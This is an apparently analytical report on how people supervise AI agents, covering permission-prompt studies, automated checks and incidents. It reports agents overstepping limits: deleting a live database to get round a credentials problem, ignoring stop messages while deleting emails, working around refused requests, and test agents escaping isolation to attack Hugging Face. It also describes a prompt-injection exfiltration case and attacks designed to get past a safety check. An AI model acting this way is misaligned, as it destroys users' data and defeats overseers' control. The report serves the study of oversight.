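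This comparison is more useful than an approval rate because it counts actual harm, but it leaves out the harmful actions that users refused. In 1,000 flagged sessions with manual approval, 63 would contain serious harm. If users prevented such harm in 7 others, they missed 90% of it, but if they prevented it in 567 others, they missed only 10%. Users also chose their mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. If a blocked attempt was enough to flag a session, the automated group would also include many sessions without harm, which would lower its percentage. Anthropic published these figures to justify its new default, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly.

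Researchers can plant harmful requests and measure how often people miss them, as Anthropic did with 1,053 paid testers. In ordinary use, a company could have experts examine a random sample of approved actions, much as reviewers did with overridden drug warnings.

### When developers plan, watch and review

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers supervised agents by setting limits beforehand, planning the task with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result.

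Most users never actively followed the agent's reasoning as it worked, and those who looked usually only glanced at it. Some suspected trouble when a run took unusually long, which is a late and unreliable sign. When users stepped in, they often failed to redirect the agent, and one developer said he had to stop it, rewrite his instructions and start again.

The researchers think the developers rarely watched the agents because they had split the work into small tasks, which the agents finished quickly. Planning and splitting tasks may therefore be a sensible substitute for watching. But agents now often take on much larger tasks, and habits that worked in mid-2025 may be less safe on tasks that size.

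Developers most often discussed reviewing the agent's work afterward, and they varied a lot in how thoroughly they did it. One read and approved every line of code that would go into a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Reviewing was hard because there was a lot of code, the developers had not written it, and each correction could change other parts of the program, which meant checking everything again.

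People reviewing an agent's code coped by taking shortcuts. Many accepted code if it passed its tests, although tests only catch the problems someone thought to test for. Others skimmed the agent's summary or looked only at the main changes. Some trusted the agent more when they knew less, such as when it used a programming library they had never worked with, which is when a reviewer is least likely to notice a mistake.

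A more recent study, *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), focused on permission decisions. The researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose several answers.

| How respondents oversee agents | Share |
|---|---|
| Interrupt, redirect or stop the agent when necessary | 69% |
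| Check the result once the agent has finished | 52% |
| Set limits in advance | 50% |
| Let the agent run with little monitoring | 40% |
| Review changes step by step | 31% |

The 69% who said they interrupt agents when necessary were not asked how often they do it or how they know it is necessary. Someone who interrupts once a month could truthfully choose that answer, so the figure need not conflict with the earlier interviews, in which developers rarely watched their agents.

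About 48% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People probably overstate how careful they are in such answers. 70% also said they pay close attention to permissions, which is hard to reconcile with the 48% who said they read requests carefully.

How closely they checked depended on the request. Three quarters checked more closely when the agent wanted to write or delete files or gain greater privileges, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected. This resembles how nurses judge alarms, and it has the same weakness, because a harmful command that looks routine gets little attention. Deadlines can also reduce checking. One interviewee with three hours to deliver a feature said he would read nothing, test whether the result worked and ship it.

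Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a sign of what users want. Some tools learn from past decisions which requests to allow automatically. If a developer approved the last 50 requests because they were tired or in a hurry, such a tool would learn to allow similar requests without asking.

Refusing a request doesn't guarantee that the agent will comply either. One interviewee refused several requests from an agent that was fixing a fault. The agent stopped asking and continued with a different approach, and the interviewee could not tell whether it was still staying within the limits. A log would count those refusals as interventions even if the agent later did what the user had wanted to prevent.

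### Reports of damaged and leaked files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines cases in which supervision and other safeguards failed. The researchers collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, about agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack and 83 identified a weakness that had not yet caused known harm.

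Problems with user review were a factor in 105 of the 290 reports (36%). In 80, the user had let actions run without approving each one. In 31, the approval prompt did not make clear what the command would do to the user's files. A few reports involved both. Faults in the software around the model were a factor in 218 reports and mistakes by the model itself in 168, so inattentive users were seldom the only cause.

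The 31 unclear prompts show why careful reading is sometimes not enough. Approving a routine-looking request to run "python3 setup.py" lets the script do whatever its author wrote, and the prompt doesn't show the script. A user could spend a full minute reading the prompt and still approve the deletion of their own files.

These reports can't establish how often supervision fails, because nobody knows how many similar cases went unreported or how many harmful actions users stopped. They also can't show how much risk bypassing checks adds. Automatically approved cases make up 28% of the total (80 cases), and 25% of Claude Code sessions start with checks bypassed, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The reports cover 13 products over two years, and someone who posts about lost files may not mention which settings they used.

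In 83% of the reports that made clear when the user noticed the harm, the user noticed it immediately. Yet in 40% of the reports that made clear whether the user could recover, the loss was at least partly permanent. Many people must therefore have noticed at once and still been too late. In 68% of the reports that described the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had happened.

Because developers mostly review an agent's work afterwards, one remedy is to keep its changes reversible until the review. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them, and prompts the user before the agent reads sensitive files. The agent noticed and undid the damage in 8 of 11 test tasks with hidden side effects, and the system held the changes from the other 3 for the user to review. Holding changes gives people much more time to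 respond, but the tests did not measure whether real users would spot the remaining damage before accepting it.

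## Experiments with people supervising AI agents

In August 2026 Anthropic published the largest experiment so far on how often people miss a harmful action they should have refused, which researchers can't measure from usage logs. The experiment was part of the company's case for making the automated check the default in Claude Code.

### One dangerous command per person

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

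Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The check's rate did not change. The testers' later rate was only slightly above the 3% at which ordinary users refuse prompts of any kind.

This fall is much steeper than the vigilance decrement in Mackworth's experiment, perhaps because a run of harmless prompts also leads people to expect another. But some of the decline may reflect differences between testers, because Anthropic does not report whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point. If it did not, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers.

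The published totals also show how often the testers and the check missed the same command.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The software check alone would have stopped 937 commands, and having a tester review every command as well would have raised that to 943. If the testers and the check made their mistakes independently, testers should have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the check missed, but they caught six. The commands that the check missed were apparently also harder for people to recognise. This kind of dependence makes it risky to multiply success rates from separate studies.

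Testers did not know which behaviour the vendor was measuring, and the sample is large enough to put the true refusal rate for such testers between about 12% and 16%. But they worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own files at risk, so they may have cared less than a developer whose agent can reach a company's live database. They also knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

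Each tester faced only one dangerous command, so the result could mean that one tester in seven reads every prompt, or that every tester reads about one prompt in seven. If some people are reliably careful, a company can give them the riskiest work.

The comparison's biggest omission is that it doesn't count safe actions the check wrongly blocked, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. One customer, Gusto, reports that about 10% of its sessions included a block, but doesn't report how many of those blocks were mistakes. Clearly dangerous commands are also the easiest kind for software to recognise. The check missed 17% of the real overreaching actions in Anthropic's earlier test. It also missed 12% of the cases that the research company Apollo Research designed to get past it, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

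Anthropic had an interest in showing that people review commands badly, but other groups have reported similar results. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *Are You Sure?* that only 8.6% of 303 participants noticed when a compromised agent was deceiving them. In the sabotage experiment that Long and colleagues cite, 94% of developers failed to detect what their agent had done. Explicit warnings from a monitoring program seem to have helped, but 56% of the developers who saw them still accepted the malicious code, and some said they "didn't dwell on" the alerts.

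### Checking the work without finding the fault

People can also miss a fault while looking for one. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people with at least basic programming skills each used a coding agent to write six short functions. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it contained an error that made the compulsory tests fail. In the last two, it contained a *silent defect*, an error that the compulsory tests did not catch. Participants were warned in the instructions that these tests covered only basic functionality.

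One function was supposed to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but the agent's version ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the total should then be zero. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal it.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). The table shows how far they got.

| What the participant did | Tasks, out of 71 |
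|---|---|
| Checked the code in some way beyond the compulsory tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed another two defects without checking for a specific risk. In 23 tasks, people did only general checks, such as rerunning an existing example or asking the agent to "check" its own code. In five, they produced output that exposed the defect but did not realise what it meant.

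Participants' confidence ratings would not have identified the failures. Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they left a defect unfixed. In the first round of three tasks, average confidence was 4.3 when they had fixed the defect and 4.1 when they had not.

Counting activity would not have identified the people who fixed the defect either, because typing speed and mouse movement were similar whether or not they fixed it. Those who fixed it spent more of their time not typing (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. They also took almost twice as long (10.8 minutes against 5.8), though some of that time presumably went on the repair. A company that counts tests run or messages sent as evidence of supervision could therefore give high ratings to people who are missing serious faults.

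Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no difference. Participants also improved from 28% to 51% after they saw their results from the first round. They checked no more often than before, but they chose better what to check and better understood what they found. Practice may explain some of the improvement, and one participant said the first-round results had made him suspect a trap.

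A visible failure may also make people check more carefully, though perhaps only briefly. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the task came straight after one with a failed test, but only one of 11 when they had completed a correct task in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence. If the difference is real, planting an occasional known error among an agent's requests would measure reviewers' attention but do little to maintain it.

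The overall rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, since participants fixed 75% of the defects in one task and 8% in another. Participants reviewed finished code at their own pace, so the experiment measures their judgement, not how quickly they would stop an agent.

### Rules written in advance

If people approve too much when an agent asks, one remedy is to have them decide what it may do before the work begins. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this in August 2026 with 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. They supervised a scripted assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or announcing publicly that the user was travelling.

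One group approved or refused every action. For another group, a language model allowed some actions and sent the rest to the participant. The last group wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Case by case | Automated routing | Advance rules |
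|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval rate when a prompt showed an overreaching action | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The group with advance rules blocked the least, 20 percentage points less than the case-by-case group after adjustment (plausible range 8 to 32). It also blocked about 14 points less than the automated routing group, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

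Participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision until the assistant asked, and they then tended to say yes. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, participants approved 133 at a prompt, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

It is less clear why they said yes more often than the other groups. People who had chosen "never" for a category saw no prompts about it, so the remaining prompts went to people who were probably more permissive. That would raise the approval rate, but it can't explain why the group blocked less overall, since the total includes everything the "never" rules blocked. Writing rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the danger, but the experiment did not test this.

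Nineteen of the 35 people with advance rules joined after random assignment had ended, but this difference in recruitment is unlikely to explain the result. Among those whom Yan assigned at random, the gap from the case-by-case group was larger, at 25 points.

With automated routing, the language model sent all seven overreaching actions to the participant, and people still approved 46% of them. Seven of the ten prompts in this group deserved a refusal, compared with seven of 18 in the case-by-case group. The laboratory experiments on alarms suggest that people would respond better when a larger share of prompts deserve a refusal, but the refusal rate was no higher than in the case-by-case group. Ten prompts may be too few for people to learn how selective a system is.

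Some of the approvals were probably sensible. Between 84% and 100% of people who received the prompt let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, a call nobody had requested but many would welcome. Approving access to private messages is harder to defend, but 35% of the case-by-case group did so, as did 74% of people with an "ask" rule for private information.

Rules written in advance led to 39% fewer interruptions than case-by-case approval, but they protected people less well and did not reliably save time. People reported feeling in control under all three arrangements. A rule that forbids an action outright can still protect someone if they are willing to write it.

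### Prompts that state the consequence

A prompt about a single action can also leave out what makes the action harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Malicious instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The auditor is an allowed recipient and the filename is ordinary, so even a careful reader could approve the request.

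The alternative prompt quotes the user's original restriction and then states what the whole sequence of actions would do: send the auditor an attachment made from raw invoice rows. The person still has to judge whether that breaks the restriction. Software produces the statement by tracking which files the agent used to make others, so it doesn't rely on the agent's own account.

In the experiment, published in November 2026, 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them malicious. Each of the four versions of the prompt went to 20 people.

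| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Exact details, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to state the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

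More information clearly helped people refuse unsafe requests, but they took longer to decide. The benefit of stating the consequence is less certain. The last two versions contained the same facts, and the one that stated the consequence had about 8 points fewer unsafe approvals after adjustment, but the difference could plausibly be anything from 20 points fewer to 4 points more. People decided about 5 seconds faster when the prompt stated the consequence. The new arrangement made no difference when a violation depended on a chain of several steps, with seven unsafe approvals out of 30 in each group.

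Half the requests in the experiment were malicious, which makes the extra refusals of safe requests look like a smaller problem than they would be in practice. Suppose only one request in 1,000 were malicious and people behaved as they did in the experiment. Out of 100,000 requests, people would refuse about 31 more malicious ones with the consequence prompt than with the short description, but also about 5,800 more safe ones. Real users who almost never saw a malicious request would probably relax and refuse fewer of both.

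The tracking software was more effective when it blocked actions without asking anyone. In a separate test with no human reviewers, one agent carried out forbidden actions in 52 of 120 malicious runs without the block and in 6 with it. The agent completed 104 of 120 legitimate tasks without the block and 100 (83%) with it. These results depend on a clearly stated restriction and a complete record of the agent's steps. When part of the record was missing, the software blocked many more actions it could not assess, and legitimate completions fell to 77%.

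### Clearer records of what the agent did

Many people review an agent's work only after it finishes, so a better record of its steps might help them find mistakes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, February 2026) reported three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company. The agent, Microsoft's Magentic-UI, uses a web browser on a person's behalf and keeps a written record with screenshots.

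People using the existing record missed small errors that changed the result. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, and ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The agent's most common mistake was to estimate the child's ticket price when it could not find it. This happened six times, and only three people noticed.

The researchers then compared three kinds of summary. People recognised 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary was tested on different tasks, so the comparison is rough. But people who accepted wrong answers often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart can show a sensible sequence of steps but leave out a mistake within one of them.

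The final design linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant part of the record. In a controlled test, participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new design and 35 of 48 with the ordinary record, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When they correctly identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new design and 271 with the ordinary record. But when they mistakenly accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new design, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6.

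Part of this false confidence may come from the green ticks beside requirements. The researchers based the ticks on the agent's own record, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent had wrongly recorded it as complete. The new design made reviews faster but did not improve detection, and it made people more confident in their wrong judgments. Even the faster reviews took almost four minutes, about five times as long as a typical Claude Code turn.

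### A display for several agents

In August 2026, Long and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to the problem of supervising many agents. They tested their display, ParallelPilot, which shows the state of every coding agent in one place and signals when an agent finishes, reports an error, asks a question or gets stuck. It also helps the developer divide work between agents. Sixteen developers worked for up to 20 minutes with it and up to 20 without it.

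Developers completed 63% more programming tasks per minute with the display. They rated their ability to notice that an agent had finished or needed them at 6.2 out of 7, up from 3.6 without it. But their rating of how well their interventions redirected the agents hardly changed, from 3.9 to 4.1. Nine developers saw no difference in how easy the agents' work was to verify, four found it easier with the display and three found it easier without.

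The four signals show only whether an agent has finished, reported an error, asked a question or got stuck, so the display could show an agent as working normally while it deletes the wrong files. The researchers did not plant harmful actions or require developers to review the code, so they did not test whether developers would detect problems. Some developers thought the display had made them less familiar with the work, because they no longer had to reconstruct what each agent was doing. One said it made them "less likely to ask follow-up questions" or inspect the work deeply.

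The display can also add up to about 4.5 seconds to *d*, the delay before an alert, because it collects conversations from one of the coding tools every two seconds and refreshes its view about every 2.5 seconds. That hardly matters for a finished task, but it is half the time available to stop a nine-second database deletion.

The experiment is good evidence that such a display makes parallel work faster and more comfortable. Developers also believed they noticed more, but nobody checked this against the times when agents needed them.

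### Manual and automated approval in real use

Anthropic's review of flagged sessions from May and June 2026 is the main evidence on whether the advantage of automated checks carries over from experiments to real work. Serious unrequested harm, meaning a severity rating of 7 or more, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Ratings ran from 0, for something like overwriting a temporary file, to 10, for irreversible damage to a whole company. The manual sessions did worse at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

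Users chose their own mode, so the whole gap could come from differences in the work they did in each mode. Suppose serious harm occurs in 10% of flagged sessions involving live systems and in 1% of other flagged sessions, regardless of mode. If 59% of the flagged manual sessions and 16% of the flagged automated ones involved live systems, the overall rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the check prevented nothing.

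An imbalance in that direction is plausible, because Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to live infrastructure. That gives cautious users doing dangerous work a reason to choose manual approval. But the gap also appears at lower levels of severity, which is some evidence against this explanation, because work away from live systems can cause minor harm too.

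The comparison could also understate the check's benefit, because agents work longer without interruption when the check is on, and longer sessions have more opportunities for harm. Anthropic drew the sessions only from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data, and those accounts may not be typical. The company could have resolved much of this uncertainty by switching a random half of its accounts to the check before changing the default for everyone.

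### Time to stop with several agents

No published experiment appears to have measured how long people take to stop a harmful action while supervising several agents. Long and colleagues had people supervise several agents but recorded no stopping times. Anthropic planted a harmful action but measured whether people refused a command awaiting approval, not how quickly they interrupted a working agent. In the experiments by Yan and by Hossain and colleagues, typical decisions took between about 8 and 39 seconds. Those times start when the person is prompted for an answer, so they exclude the time someone supervising several agents would take to notice a problem in one of them.

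To measure how late someone stopped an agent, experimenters need to know when that person should have stepped in, which is hard to establish. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026), three reviewers with plenty of time used the same instructions to mark where an agent's work needed intervention, and they barely agreed. Experimenters could avoid this problem by planting an unmistakable event at a known time, as the telemetry trial did with a simulated cardiac arrest.

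The experiment would also have to be large. If people noticed a planted action as rarely as Anthropic's testers did, researchers would need about 370 participants to record 50 response times. Testing four numbers of agents would take almost 1,500 participants. Planting several events per person would reduce the number of participants needed, but anyone who noticed the first event would probably watch more closely for the next.

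Because so many people never responded, the most useful result would be the share of participants who stopped the agent before the damage became permanent, reported separately for each number of agents supervised.

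## Incidents in which the stop came late or failed

Until someone runs such an experiment, real incidents are the main evidence of what happens when people have to stop a machine that is already doing damage. In accounts involving AI agents, an escalator, airliners and robotaxis, the stop failed at a different step each time.

### Stop messages from a phone

In late February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs safety and alignment at Meta's "superintelligence" lab, was trying out OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps. She had told it to confirm before acting, but it began deleting emails from her inbox in bulk. Yue noticed and messaged it from her phone to stop, but it kept deleting. She had to "RUN to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb", she wrote in a post that Krebs on Security (2026) quotes. The agent deleted hundreds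 of emails, according to the OECD's AI-generated summary, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*.

Yue noticed the trouble, judged it correctly and acted. The delay came afterwards, in *s*, the time between a person's first action and the halt. If the agent was deleting two emails a second and she needed 30 seconds to give up on the phone and reach the computer, it deleted 60 emails after her first attempt to stop it.

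A stop message in a chat is only text, and the model may not follow it. Perez points out that a model's output has no effect until a program carries it out, so a person can halt an agent by shutting down that program, cutting its connection or revoking its passwords and keys. A user can often revoke a program's access to an email account from a phone, but few people would think to do this while their messages are disappearing.

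Remote stops also need a way to verify who sent the command. Perez cites a case in which a stranger changed his display name to match the owner's and got an agent to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrator privileges.

Even a proper stop command may not take effect at once. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested widely used agent software and found actions that completed after a cancellation. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, Joshi (2026) proposes that no new tool call or request should start after a stop, but Joshi's own program failed part of its checklist item on stopping. To measure *s*, researchers therefore have to time the end of the last action, which may come after the screen shows that the agent has stopped.

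Sometimes the people who notice the harm have no control over the agents. In July 2026, during an internal OpenAI test, about 1,200 agents that the company had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and reached the open internet. About 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. Only OpenAI could shut down the agents, and it traced the intrusion to them four days later.

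### Nine seconds

The nine-second database deletion that Computing reported happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental businesses. The coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it hit a problem with its credentials. To get round it, the agent deleted a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider, with a single request and without asking anyone. The deletion destroyed the live customer database and its backups, which Railway kept on the same volume.

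The outage lasted 30 hours. PocketOS worked from a three-month-old backup until Railway recovered the data, which took two days. PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, spent a day helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

The queueing example gave a 10% chance of judging an alert within nine seconds, which is probably too optimistic here. Once Railway had received the request, stopping Cursor would probably not have stopped the deletion. A person would have had to step in earlier, when they could have seen only an agent trying to fix a credentials problem.

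Crane called for stricter confirmations, access keys with narrower permissions, proper backups, simpler recovery and better guardrails for agents. Narrower keys look like the strongest measure, because a key that worked only in the test environment would have blocked the deletion even with nobody watching. A confirmation would have paused the request, but the user might well have approved it. Only 13.6% of Anthropic's testers refused a clearly dangerous command, and this deletion could have looked like routine cleanup of a test volume.

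If a cloud provider kept every deleted volume recoverable for 48 hours, a supervisor would have two days to notice a mistake instead of nine seconds. Railway eventually recovered the data, so the lasting harm to PocketOS was the outage and the work of coping with it.

Written instructions did not protect Yue or Crane. When Crane asked the agent to explain what it had done, it replied that it had broken a rule against destructive commands. But the rule it quoted was about git, a tool for managing versions of code, and a request to delete a cloud volume is not a git command, so the rule may not have covered what happened. A model's account of its own behaviour is also weak evidence of the cause.

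### A button that nobody pressed

In the escalator death near Boston described earlier, the danger was visible and the stop button was within reach. Steven McCluskey fell at Davis station shortly before 5 a.m. on February 27, 2026, and his shirt tightened around his throat. About 12 people walked past before someone called 911 roughly 18 minutes later, according to Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe*. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21.

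Perez notes that two riders tried to help McCluskey, pulling at him briefly before moving on. The 911 call then had to reach the transit authority, whose staff got to him about four minutes after the call. The button would have stopped the steps almost immediately. Counting the first attempt to help as the response would make the delay look shorter than it was. Counting an on-call engineer's acknowledgement as the response can have the same effect, because it can come long before any useful work.

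The video can't show whether the others misjudged the danger, overlooked the button or expected someone else to act. General indifference is a poor explanation, because at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts in a study of security camera footage that Perez also cites. The comparison is limited, though, because a fight is harder to misread than a man lying at the foot of an escalator, and a station before dawn has fewer bystanders.

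People did press the button in two later accidents. In June 2026, an escalator in neighbouring Cambridge caught someone's loose clothing, and passers-by activated the emergency stop. The person was unhurt, according to the City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026). In the second accident at Davis, on July 31, a woman fell and the person just ahead of her hit the button. She injured only her hand, WHDH (2026) reported. Publicity after McCluskey's death may explain why people pressed the button in these accidents and not in his, but it may matter as much that someone who comes across a man already on the ground has more to work out.

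A team that shares a screen showing its agents' activity could have a similar problem. Everyone can see the agents and may be allowed to stop them, but unless one named person is responsible, each may leave that to the others.

### Pilots who continue to land

Airline pilots know who is responsible for abandoning a landing, yet they abandon only about 3% of unstable approaches. An approach is unstable if, at a set height above the runway, the aircraft is, for example, too fast, too high or not yet set up to land. The crew should then climb away and try again.

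The pilots' instruments show that the approach is unstable, but the pilots don't decide to break it off, and experience may encourage them to continue. Suppose that one in 1,000 continued approaches ended in an accident and that each pilot flew one unstable approach a month for 30 years. About 70% of pilots who always continued would never have an accident. Each go-around, meanwhile, uses fuel and time, and the pilot may have to explain it. People whose agents often stray slightly outside their task without doing damage could likewise learn not to stop them.

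If the limits are stricter than safety requires, many of the landings that pilots continued were safe, so the 3% figure doesn't necessarily mean that pilots judge badly the other 97% of the time. But a rule that people nearly always break gives little protection in the rare case when it matters, because by then they are in the habit of continuing.

Perez notes that certified flight-control systems may override the pilots in some situations. This carries its own risk, since flight-control software contributed to the two fatal crashes that led American regulators to ground the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019.

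### Hundreds of cars asking at once

Human supervisors can also fail because too many machines need them at once. On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Their requests arrived faster than staff could answer, and cars stood in the road waiting. Waymo eventually suspended the service and directed its cars to pull over.

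*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited company data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure probably counts some cars more than once, because Waymo's entire fleet, across all its cities, was about 3,000 cars two months later.

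People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The city's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and once waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The hotline was the backup for remote assistance, but the same outage had overloaded both.

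Waymo (2026) reported that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, or one for every 43 cars in the fleet. That may be plenty on an ordinary day, when cars run into trouble at different times. But if 300 cars asked for help at once and all 70 assistants spent a minute on each request, the last cars would wait about four minutes. During an outage, a car that got through one dark junction might have to ask again at the next. The simple queue model assumes requests arrive independently, but here a single power cut triggered them all.

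A slow answer to an approval prompt is usually harmless, but in San Francisco the delay was harmful because a car waiting in a junction blocks the road. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the episode an "operational management failure".

The order in which staff answered requests also mattered. A commentary published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society observed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. Staff who answered requests in order of arrival could have spent time on cars that had no room to move.

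Waymo's main remedy is to have its cars request confirmation less often. It introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, and it is now giving the cars more information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. In a filing to California's regulator, Waymo said that only an expert review of each stoppage could establish whether the car had needed help. Removing the checks would do little harm if most of the cars could have crossed safely by themselves. Otherwise, it would prevent some delays but increase the risk of collisions.

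At a city hearing in March 2026, the company also described a new system for handling the most urgent problems first. It declined to say how many operators it has relative to the size of its operating fleet, or when it would have enough capacity to respond faster.

### A count of 1,213 AI incidents

Perez's finding that nothing stopped the system in about 80% of incidents comes from the May 2026 version of the AI Incident Database, which covers reported harms and near misses. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, coded the incidents separately, using definitions Perez fixed in advance. He resolved their disagreements by a set procedure and excluded 187 incidents in which AI played only an incidental part. The table shows what stopped the system in the 241 incidents where something did stop it.

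| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A decision by a private organisation, such as the developer | 76 |
| An order from a government agency or executive | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 |
| A technical cutoff inside the system, in real time | 32 |

Most of these stops ended the use of a system rather than interrupting a harmful action in time. Perez counts as stops the grounding of the 737 MAX after two crashes and Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018 after one of its cars killed a pedestrian. Only the 32 real-time cutoffs, under 3% of all the incidents, closely resemble stopping an agent while it is working.

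What counts as a stop is also inconsistent. A shopping mall withdrew its security robots within days of one hitting a child, but Perez did not count this as a stop because the harm was already done. Uber's suspension could be excluded for the same reason.

Perez concluded that a stop would have been possible in all 972 incidents that had none. In 340, someone could have used an existing switch or legal power but didn't. In 506, the technical means existed but nobody had the authority to use them or require their use, and in 126 the technology was missing. The next table divides the incidents by how independently the system acted. The counts of unused stops follow from Perez's other figures by subtraction.

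| Type of system | Stopped | Stop available but unused | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not agentic (883 incidents) | 155 | 190 | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a human decision (210) | 48 | 103 | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic (120) | 38 | 47 | 5 | 30 |

Agentic systems, which pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision, were stopped in 32% of incidents, compared with 18% for non-agentic systems. In 47 of the 82 incidents (57%) in which an agentic system was not stopped, someone could have stopped it but didn't, compared with 26% for non-agentic systems. Missing authority explains most of the unstopped incidents overall, but very few of those involving agentic systems.

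In those 47 cases, the person who could have stopped the system may have been a regulator or an executive rather than someone watching it, so the cases still do not measure inattention by supervisors. Perez's agentic category also includes self-driving cars and robots. Of its 30 incidents with missing technology, 15 involved vehicles, eight robots and only six software agents. Half of the incidents in the database date from 2024 or later, but coding agents became common only towards the end of that period.

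Perez found that the system itself resisted being stopped in only two of the 1,213 incidents. In one, from 2022, a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it.

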